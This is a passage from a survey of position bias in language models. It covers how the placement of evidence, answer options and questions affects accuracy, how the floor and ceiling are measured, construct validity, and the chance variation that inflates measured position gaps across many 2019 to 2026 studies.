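The paper concludes that larger models have smaller gaps. The table supports this mainly for the step from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, where the average gap falls from 8.0 points to 4.1. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a clearly smaller average gap.

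Language affects the gap about as much as size does above 8 billion parameters. The average gap over all eight models is 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. Both DeepSeek models have a gap of more than 6 points in Arabic but less than 3 in English. Testing them only in English would therefore understate how much the place of the evidence affects their performance for many users.

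This test was also easier than the original because its distractors were random documents from the same dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues used the passages that a search system rated most relevant. A passage about an unrelated subject is easier to reject than one about another Nobel laureate. Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from this difference, and a system that answers from search results will usually face the harder kind of distractor. The study also doesn't report how the models scored without any documents, so it's unclear how many answers they already knew.

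### Reasoning before the answer

The same study compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with and without long written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, accuracy was more even across the five positions. The paper plots these results but does not give the size of the gaps.

To find out why reasoning helped, the researchers examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with reasoning than without. In 38% of these cases, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 28%, it cited supporting documents but not the most relevant one. The remaining 34% had no clear explanation.

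These causes fit the idea that reasoning lets a model compare candidate documents before answering. But the researchers chose the questions by the total number of correct answers, so a question that went from wrong at every position to right at every position would count too. The analysis therefore explains the rise in accuracy better than it explains why accuracy becomes more even across positions. Reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive.

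### The order of the options

Multiple-choice tests have a different position effect, caused by the order of the answer options rather than the place of the evidence. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* measured it on MMLU by putting the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy gap between positions was 15.3 points when it answered directly, 56.9 when the prompt also included five example questions, and 5.1 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-5.2's gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. On translated questions, the gap could be large even with step-by-step thinking, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Models generally did best when the correct option came first, whereas with documents they did well when the evidence was at either end. Such a preference can raise a model's score if the answer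 key uses the preferred position more often than the others, and language models write uneven answer keys. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions, and nearly all put the correct answer at D too rarely. Llama models often favored A, and Gemini models favored B and C.

### A collapse at 32,000 tokens

A June 2026 study seems to contradict the finding of small gaps. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the models made almost no use of evidence in the first 80% of the input.

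Xia's measure separates what a model gets from the text from what it knows already:

U = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S is the score with the full input, S₀ is the score with no evidence, and S₁ is the score with only the relevant evidence. A utilization U of 1 means that the model gets as much from the full input as from the evidence alone, and 0 means that the input adds nothing. On questions from HotpotQA, for example, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.241 with no evidence, 0.733 with the full input and 0.767 with the evidence alone:

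U = (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.94

Xia calculates U for groups of similar questions and averages the results, which gives 0.91 in this case. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Xia leaves out groups where the evidence alone doesn't raise the score, because they have no benefit to recover. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, U would have been below 0 at the worst position.

For the test of length and position, Xia generated 3,200 artificial examples. They covered four input lengths, ten evidence positions, four types of reasoning and four kinds of distractor. Models can't know the answers to artificial questions in advance, so S₀ is close to 0. These are the average utilizations over the ten positions:

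| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

With inputs of 32,000 tokens, utilization was at most 0.11 when the evidence was in the first eight tenths of the input. It was between 0.43 and 0.50 when the evidence was in the ninth tenth. In the last tenth, it was 1.00 for both Qwen models and 0.75 for Gemma.

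### Length, model size or task?

Model size doesn't explain why these results are so much worse than those with 20 documents. Qwen3-14B falls between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in size, and those two models from the same family had English position gaps of only 3.5 and 2.8 points. Xia also tested two other models on artificial inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest model in the study, had the highest F1 with the full input (0.73), followed by Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters (0.62). The three original models scored between 0.51 and 0.54.

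The type of question affects utilization. With the full input, the three original models averaged between 0.72 and 0.91 on HotpotQA but only between 0.37 and 0.61 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset. But the artificial questions weren't too hard in themselves, since both Qwen models had a utilization of at least 0.98 on them at 4,000 tokens. When a search program first reduced the input to three short extracts, the Qwen models stayed at 0.999 or above for every original input length.

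The remaining difference is input length. The 20-document inputs of Liu and colleagues fit into 4,000 tokens, and the inputs in the October 2026 study, which copied their arrangement, are probably about as long. Both 2026 studies found that the Qwen models used the evidence well on inputs this short, so the contradiction concerns only longer inputs.

But the numbers for longer inputs are suspiciously regular. Utilization roughly halves each time the length doubles, and the product of the two hardly changes:

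0.6 × 8,000 = 0.3 × 16,000 = 0.15 × 32,000 = 4,800

This is what one would expect if the models received only about the last 4,800 tokens of every input. The results by position also fit. Each tenth of a 32,000-token input has 3,200 tokens, and Xia put the evidence at the middle of a tenth. Evidence in the last tenth is therefore about 1,600 tokens from the end, within the limit. Evidence in the ninth tenth is about 4,800 tokens from the end, right at the limit, and utilization there was close to one half. Any earlier evidence would be missing, and utilization for those positions was close to zero.

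If attention weakened gradually with distance, three models from two families probably wouldn't show such a sharp boundary at the same place. A simpler explanation is that the software running the models cut off the beginning of long inputs. Xia set the software's limit to 32,768 tokens and left the longest inputs out of the main comparison because they might exceed it. But if that setting didn't take effect, the inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens would have lost their beginnings too.

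Other results make truncation more plausible. In the experiment with shifted position numbers, Llama-3-8B averaged 57 on RULER with 64,000-token inputs even after ordinary long-text training. A model that could use only the last 4,800 tokens would probably have scored much lower. Xia's test can't support a conclusion about how these models read long inputs until someone repeats it and counts the tokens that reach the model.

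Separate evidence suggests a preference for later text. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. One task removed a sentence from a report and asked the models to choose it from several options. Errors were most common when the gap was early in the report and became rarer towards the end.

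This test mixes the effect of position with the effect of content, because the sentences missing from the beginning of a report are different from those missing from the end. Opening sentences might be harder for any reader to restore, perhaps because less text comes before them. Li and colleagues also found that models tended to choose early options such as A and B, so the task involves two position effects.

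### More text around the same evidence

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by keeping the evidence and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Arjmandi (2026) did this in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* with BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts, such as who went to the kitchen or picked up the milk, through the text of old books. The questions are about people and objects, and the inputs had up to 32,000 tokens.

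Arjmandi shortened each input to a quarter of its length in two ways. One kept all the facts and removed book text between them. The other removed the middle of the input, whatever was in it. These are the percentages of correct answers on 240 examples:

| Model | Full input | Quarter length, facts kept | Quarter length, middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 15.8 |
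| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 30.8 |

Removing irrelevant text helped Haiku and Sonnet but made almost no difference to Opus and GPT-5.5. The two stronger models evidently found the facts about as well in the full input as in the shortened one. Haiku's low scores may be partly due to the answer format, since only an exact answer in the first line of the response counted.

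The last column shows that cutting the middle of an input can hurt accuracy, even if models use it badly, as the 2023 results suggest. When Arjmandi removed the middle, fewer than 1% of the examples still contained all the facts, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by about two thirds. The models were therefore still using evidence in the middle, though it may be harder to use.

Shortening the input doesn't always help, even when the evidence stays. In a test where models had to reproduce one reply from a long conversation with many similar requests, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after irrelevant turns were removed. When models had to trace connections in a list of links, with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, removing irrelevant links had no significant effect on any of the four models.

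### Whole documents and gold pages

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. People wrote all the questions and marked the pages that contain the evidence. The documents for questions about tables and mixed layouts average 102 pages, while those for questions about charts have one page.

The researchers gave the models the question alone, the gold pages (those with the evidence), the three pages that a search system ranked highest, or the whole document. Another language model judged the answers, with half credit for partly correct ones. The last column below applies Xia's formula to the published averages:

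| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Top three pages | Whole document | Utilization, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | 0.55 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 0.96 |

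Gemini 2.5 Pro and MUSE Glimmer do equally well with the gold pages but lose 18 and 21 points when given the whole document. GPT-6 Astra loses 4.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5 loses 2.6. The loss on long documents is probably somewhat larger than these averages, because more than a quarter of the test questions are about single-page charts, where the whole document is the gold page.

The two newest models in the table now have more trouble reading the evidence than finding it. Even when given the gold pages, GPT-6 Astra falls 19.8 points short of full accuracy, about four times what it loses when it has to search the document. Tables are especially difficult. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the relevant tables to the gold pages, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, an older model, rose by 13.2 points on table questions.

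Extra pages can also cause errors after a model has found the right page. When the top three pages included all the gold pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower than with the gold pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points under the same conditions.

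Document length still affects the newest models. On documents of up to 100 pages, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 to 8 points higher with the whole document than with the three pages ranked highest by a search system. On longer documents, the whole document gave them only 1.6 to 3.5 more points, even though the search system missed more of the gold pages there. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower with the whole document than with three pages on documents of more than 20 pages, and 11.5 points lower on those of more than 100.

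For documents of more than eight pages, the models read the pages in batches and then combined their findings, so these results don't measure how well a model handles one very long input. A wrong answer could come from missing the evidence within a batch or from losing it when the findings were combined. Batching also weakens any effect of position, since a page from the middle of a document may be the first page of its batch.

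### Question first or last

Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so a question placed after the documents cannot affect how the model processes them. Liu and colleagues tested whether this causes the U-shaped curve by putting the question both before and after the text. Accuracy became nearly perfect on the pairs of random identifiers, where the model only has to find an exact match, but the pattern hardly changed with documents, where it has to choose among passages on similar subjects.

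When the question appears only once, its place can make a large difference. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared the two orders in nine models with at most 13 billion parameters, using single passages from three datasets. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model and dataset | Question first | Passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and datasets | 36.4 | 49.9 |
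| GPT-J, Natural Questions | 33.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, Natural Questions | 28.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2, SQuAD | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| GPT-J, AdversarialQA | 47.2 | 46.2 |

If models benefited from reading the passage with the question in mind, we would expect the opposite result. The prompt format may be responsible. When the question came first, the prompt ended with the passage, without another request for an answer. Only two of the nine models were instruction-tuned, and a model that isn't may continue the passage instead of answering. Putting the question both before and after the passage avoids this problem.

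The scoring adds some uncertainty. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. By this measure, Llama 2 had an accuracy of 58.1% on Natural Questions with the passage first, but when Shaier and colleagues read 100 of these responses, they judged 82% correct. If the automatic score misses more correct answers in one order than in the other, the real difference may be larger or smaller than the table shows.

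These models are now old, but the 2026 medical test with misleading remarks suggests that text just before the question still strongly influences some newer ones.

### Position and the newest models

For the newest models, accuracy by position is harder to find than overall accuracy on long inputs. For example, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which accepts inputs of one million tokens, gives benchmark scores at that length but doesn't show how accuracy depends on where the evidence is.

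Kimi K3's design gives some reason to expect a change. In an ordinary model, each word's attention to earlier words must add up to 1, even when none of them is useful. Much of that attention then goes to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In one model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention. A small addition that lets the model reduce the output of attention lowered this to 4.8%. The modified model also scored 58.8 on RULER with 128,000-token inputs, compared with 31.7 without the addition.

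Kimi K3 uses the same addition in its 24 ordinary attention layers. Its other 69 layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead of attending to every earlier word, and the model does not encode position separately.

Removing the attention sink may not make a model read its input evenly. Rizwan and colleagues tested four tiny models with different combinations of these features and found that the strength of the sink and the position bias changed independently of each other. They measured position bias by subtracting accuracy for evidence in the first quarter of the input from accuracy for evidence in the last quarter. The result may not carry over to a model of Kimi K3's size, because the tiny models had only about one million parameters and the addition that nearly removed the sink in the larger model didn't have that effect in them.

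## When does a failed test show that a model cannot read?

Suppose a model correctly answers "What causes precipitation to fall?" but gets it wrong after researchers move the sentence containing the answer. The error shows that the model never read the passage and had only learned where answers tend to appear only if a competent reader would still have answered correctly and nothing else explains the error.

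A model may fail a test for reasons other than an inability to read. The change to the passage may have made the reference answer wrong. The training data may have been as consistent with a positional rule as with reading. Questions whose answers lie in the positions where the model does worse may be harder for everyone, and a small drop in score may be due to chance.

### What would count as reading?

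Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) defend question answering as a test of comprehension in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*. They draw on Alan Turing's idea that a machine can show understanding by using language with people, because no formal notation captures the full meaning of a paragraph. They postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They call this sufficient but not necessary, since there are surely other ways to show understanding.

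On this account, a model that can answer every question understands the passage, but a model that fails on one might understand it too. A failure shows a lack of understanding only if anyone who understands the passage can answer the question. Burges's 2013 definition of comprehension supplies this premise. As Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) report it in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers answer correctly. Taken strictly, this definition lets a single failure show that a model doesn't comprehend the passage, and hardly any person would meet that standard either. In practice, researchers compare a model's error rate with people's.

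Sugawara and colleagues also draw on a psychological account of how people read, the construction–integration model. It has three levels:

- **Surface structure:** the words and grammar of each sentence.
- **Textbase:** the statements in the text and the local links between them, such as whom a pronoun refers to.
- **Situation model:** a coherent picture of the whole situation, including times, places, causes and intentions, which also uses the reader's background knowledge.

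Their example is a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, wanders off and goes into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the surface structure of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" should require the textbase, because the reader has to connect "she" with the princess and the climb with an escape, though a model might answer it just by looking for a place. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a situation model, which most datasets hardly test.

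These levels limit what we can learn by moving sentences. The more a question depends on links between sentences, the fewer ways we can rearrange the passage without affecting the question. Position tests therefore work best on questions about single sentences. A model that fails them has a serious fault, but passing them is only weak evidence that it can handle the higher levels.

Sugawara and colleagues ask for evidence that a correct answer came from the skill the question was meant to test, though they don't ask models to read the way people do. Psychologists call this kind of concern construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one version, from Messick and Kane, in which validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a score to its interpretation. Concluding that a model cannot read requires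 many more assumptions than reporting that it lost ten points when the answer moved.

### Does the question still have one right answer?

Some benchmark questions are faulty before anyone changes them. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) showed people 648 question-passage pairs from RACE, a collection of English exams. For 18.3% of the pairs, all three judges said there was no single correct answer. The share was 3.4% in OneStopQA, which Berzak and colleagues wrote themselves.

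By one estimate, faulty questions limit meaningful accuracy on RACE to about 88.8%. RoBERTa-large scored 82.9%, so roughly 11 of its 17 points of error could come from the questions. University students in a laboratory scored 84.7% on RACE and 95.3% on OneStopQA, which suggests that the faults affect people too.

An altered test needs its own human check, like the one Jia and Liang made for their inserted sentences. People should answer both versions, because their errors on the altered version could come from the change or from faults already in the original.

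Researchers also need to know which text to move. In OneStopQA, annotators marked the critical span, the part of the passage needed to answer the question. RoBERTa scored 86.0% with the whole passage and 87.3% with only the critical span. Without that span it scored 41.1%, not much more than the 37.2% it scored with no passage. Researchers who move the critical span can therefore be fairly sure they have moved the evidence. In other datasets, a second sentence may also support the answer, in which case a stable score after moving only one of them proves little.

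### What is the score without the passage?

Berzak and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on RACE without the passages, and it still chose the correct option for 47.1% of the questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. When they also removed the questions and left only the options, RoBERTa scored 40.0%.

A model's score without the evidence is its floor, and a drop is hard to interpret without one. Suppose a change to the passages lowers a model's accuracy on RACE from 83% to 50%. Measured from 25%, the model seems to keep 43% of what the passage gave it:

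(50 − 25) / (83 − 25) = 0.43

Measured from a floor of 47%, it keeps only 8%:

(50 − 47) / (83 − 47) = 0.08

A model can learn to answer 47.1% of RACE questions correctly by guessing. A RoBERTa trained with the passages can learn to use them instead, so it may be less accurate when it has to guess.

People can't easily tell which questions a model can guess by trying to guess the answers themselves. Without the passage, people chose the correct option for about 39% of the RACE questions, and RoBERTa did so for 47%. Both were correct on 18%, which is the overlap we would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.47 × 0.39 ≈ 0.18). The same calculation for OneStopQA gives 12%, which also matches the published overlap. Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa uses statistical patterns in the questions and options that are difficult for people to notice.

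Models can also score well without the passage on questions that have no answer options. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* describes a 2018 experiment by Kaushik and Lipton on bAbI, a set of artificial tasks. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the best model given both the question and the passage.

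Newer models can still answer some questions without reading the text. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason before answering still beat chance when they see only the options. Large language models also remember facts from training. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents use long records, researchers gave three models all 1,604 questions without the documents and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly.

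The instructions affect what such a check finds. The *RECON* prompt told the models to abstain when they weren't confident, so it mainly caught facts they knew. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) told six models to guess even when unsure, so its results also include lucky guesses. It estimated that models would answer about 3% of its questions correctly by chance, because these are yes-or-no questions or offer two choices.

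Measuring the floor of every model in the test is safer than removing questions, since a newer model may know answers that the filtering models didn't. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) adds the requirement that models can solve the task when the text is short. Otherwise, a low score on a long text may only mean that the task was too hard.

### Did the training data rule out the positional rule?

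One objection to Ko and colleagues' experiment with first-sentence answers is that the rules "mark the words that answer the question" and "mark the words in the first sentence that answer the question" give the same result on all 28,263 training questions. Learning the narrower rule was therefore consistent with the data, and that rule even gives a lower training loss.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, made this objection precise. They argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it requires. If the data are insufficient, a failure may come from a gap that no model could overcome. To check whether the data are sufficient, they divide a task into steps and use a simple learner that memorizes the result of each step for every input it sees. The training data are fair if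 this learner then performs the whole task perfectly.

One of their examples has eight logical formulas of the form "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B", where A and B are each true or false. They train a learner on four and test it on the other four. The training formulas include both "not true" and "not false", and cover every combination of truth values for "if … then", so the learner can work out the formulas it hasn't seen. If "not true" had never appeared in training, the learner would have had to guess its value.

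Whether it is fair to train a model only on answers in the first sentence and test it on answers in later ones depends on how we divide up the task. If the model compares the question with one sentence at a time and keeps the best answer, position is not an input to any step, so what the model learns about matching questions to sentences applies throughout the passage. But if position is an input, the test is unfair, because the model has never seen a later sentence that contained the answer.

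One reply to the objection is that only the method that ignores position counts as reading. Anyone who understands "Where do droplets collide with ice crystals?" can see that "the atmosphere" is not the passage's answer, whatever the previous answers had in common, so a reader shouldn't need examples to rule out the first-sentence rule.

This reply is stronger for large language models than for BERT. BERT received no instructions, so the training examples were its only information about the task, whereas a large language model is given the task in words. If the prompt asks for an answer based on the documents, and accuracy falls when the relevant document moves, ambiguous training examples are a much weaker excuse for the failure.

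Even for BERT, the objection changes what the failure shows but does not explain it away. After training on the same questions with the passages cut after the first sentence, BERT's F1 was 81.18 instead of 37.48, so it could learn from these questions how to find answers in later sentences. The failed test shows what BERT had learned from one training set and is poor evidence about what it could learn.

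*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to tell whether a model fails because of a gap in its training data or a weakness in the model itself. Researchers briefly train the model on a small sample of the altered questions, then retest it on both the original and altered tests. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the altered test, the model probably has a weakness. Its score on the original test may also fall, which suggests that habits that help with one set of questions hurt with the other.

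But a model can also pass the second test by learning the pattern of the altered questions. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, used reports of football matches in which one word changes the answer, such as "almost" in "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away". They counted only questions that a model answered correctly before the change, to exclude errors caused by unfamiliar subject matter. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD got 11% of these right after the change. With 1,000 altered examples added to its training, it got 92%.

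The researchers then moved "almost" to a position where it doesn't change whether the event happened, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away". Models trained on words of this kind scored 94% on the original changes but answered only 0.03% of these new questions correctly. They had learned to reject any sentence containing such a word, much as BiDAF learned to avoid the last sentence after training on AddSent. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that tests of this type can show that a model lacks a skill, but a high score doesn't prove that it has the skill.

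### How large a gap can chance produce?

The position gap, the best accuracy minus the worst, is too large on average, because it compares the luckiest position with the unluckiest.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% wherever the answer lies, and researchers test five positions with 500 different questions each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score:

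√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The five measured scores will scatter around 80%. For five values from a normal distribution, the expected difference between the largest and the smallest is 2.326 standard deviations. Engineers use this constant to monitor manufacturing, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it for different numbers of values. The expected gap is therefore

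2.326 × 1.79 = 4.2 points

for a model with no position bias at all. With ten positions the constant is 3.078 and the expected gap is 5.5 points, so testing more positions makes the same model look more biased.

The measured gap also overstates the true gap on average when there is a real bias. The highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score at the truly best position, and the lowest is at most as high as the measured score at the truly worst position. The measured gap is therefore at least as large as the difference between the measured scores at those two positions, which equals the true gap on average.

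Using the same 500 questions at every position reduces the problem. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, all five scores fall together and the gap stays the same. Miller expresses this with the variance of a difference between two scores, A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the model tends to get the same questions right in both positions. If r is the correlation between its results at any two positions, the expected gap from chance becomes

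4.2 × √(1 − r)

When the same questions are used at every position, the threshold depends on how well the results at different positions agree. It is 2.9 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.9 points for 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that moving the evidence from one position to another changes the result for 32 of the 500 questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reused its questions across positions, so 4.2 points is too high a threshold for its English gaps of 2.1 to 6.8 points.

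Asking several questions about each passage makes a test's score less precise than asking the same number of unrelated questions, because one confusing passage can cause errors on all of its questions. Miller reports a case in which the DROP benchmark had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the benchmark was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. For the high-school part of RACE, the standard error grew by only a tenth.

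Reusing questions doesn't remove the variation in a model's own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions.

Random variation in a model's answers also distorts results when researchers count only questions that the model first answered correctly. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, it will get only about 80% of those questions right the second time, even if nothing has changed. Researchers can measure this drop by repeating the unaltered test, then compare it with the drop on the altered test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind, comparing two sets of answers from the same model.

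A small test can miss a real effect. In *Lost at the End* (2026), a model answered 240 questions about images with the help of ten retrieved passages. When the first passage already contained the answer, a second passage with the answer in last place added 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.3. The paper concludes that the benefit was less than 6.25 points, not that the second passage was useless. It says that a test of this size could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.83 points.

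### One document in ten places

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) built most of these precautions into one experiment. They used the ten-document version of the test from *Lost in the Middle*, with one gold document and nine distractors for each question. For every question they wrote ten prompts that differed only in the position of the gold document. Every position therefore has the same questions, distractors and amount of text, whereas sorting existing questions by answer position would give each position different questions, some harder than others.

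The researchers used two further prompts to measure each model's floor, with no gold document, and its ceiling, with the gold document alone. They made two fixed comparisons instead of using the position gap, which is the difference between best and worst accuracy. Primacy is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. Both can be negative, so chance doesn't push them upwards as it does the position gap.

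To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 800 questions at random from their set of 800, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 10,000 times, keeping all ten answers to a question together and recalculating the results each time. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these results.

They compared a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, with two state-space models, which carry what they have read forward in a running summary instead of using attention. The three models (Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2) have 2.7 or 2.8 billion parameters and learned from the same collection of text. The results are in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets:

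| Model | Primacy | Recency | No gold document | Gold document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (Transformer) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) | 9.1 | 64.0 |
| Mamba (state-space) | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) | 11.5 | 61.5 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space) | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) | 12.8 | 61.9 |

Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2 all scored higher with the gold document at the end than in the middle, but only Pythia also scored higher with it at the start than in the middle. The difference between the start and middle scores was 5.3 points higher for Pythia than for Mamba, and 7.0 points higher than for Mamba-2. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

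The gold document on its own raises Pythia's accuracy by 54.9 points, so a primacy of 5.2 points is about a tenth of what the document can contribute. Pythia also gets 36% of the questions wrong when it is given only the gold document, and position can't explain those errors. The position effect is evidence that Pythia makes less use of a document in the middle, but not that it can't read the document.

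A flat curve can be misleading too. Behera and colleagues compared Transformers and state-space models at five sizes. The difference in primacy between them was close to zero at the two smallest sizes and between 5.3 and 6.9 points at the three larger ones. But the smallest Transformer answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly when given only the gold document. It had almost no accuracy to lose, so its lack of position bias is not evidence of robustness. The opposite problem arose in a simpler search task, where the state-space models found every item at every position, so the task was too easy to show a difference.

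One study tested whether attention causes the primacy effect by comparing an 8-billion-parameter state-space model with a hybrid of the same size, trained on the same data, that has some attention layers. The primacy effect was 0.8 points in the pure state-space model, with an interval that includes zero, and 2.7 points in the hybrid, with an interval that excludes zero. The difference between the two effects was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4, so the comparison doesn't establish whether attention causes the effect.

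The researchers also checked the procedure with a Transformer on 200 questions. Moving a sham gold document produced a primacy of only 0.5 points, as it should, although the interval ran from about −3 to 4. Reordering the distractors changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

The prompt mattered as much as the type of model. With the question both before and after the documents, a state-space model's primacy rose from 0 to 10.3 points. With the question only before them, its recency fell from 7.0 points to 1.0. A different template lowered a Transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. These are rough estimates from at most 200 questions, and the new prompts changed several things at once. Still, primacy that a new template can nearly remove is not a fixed property of the model, and a test with a single prompt can't establish that primacy is fixed.

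Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory. Pythia and the state-space models differ in depth and position encoding as well as in their use of attention. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, had a primacy of 4.1 to 7.6 points, but the study includes no models close to today's strongest. The researchers have not yet used the other 1,855 questions they set aside to confirm the findings.
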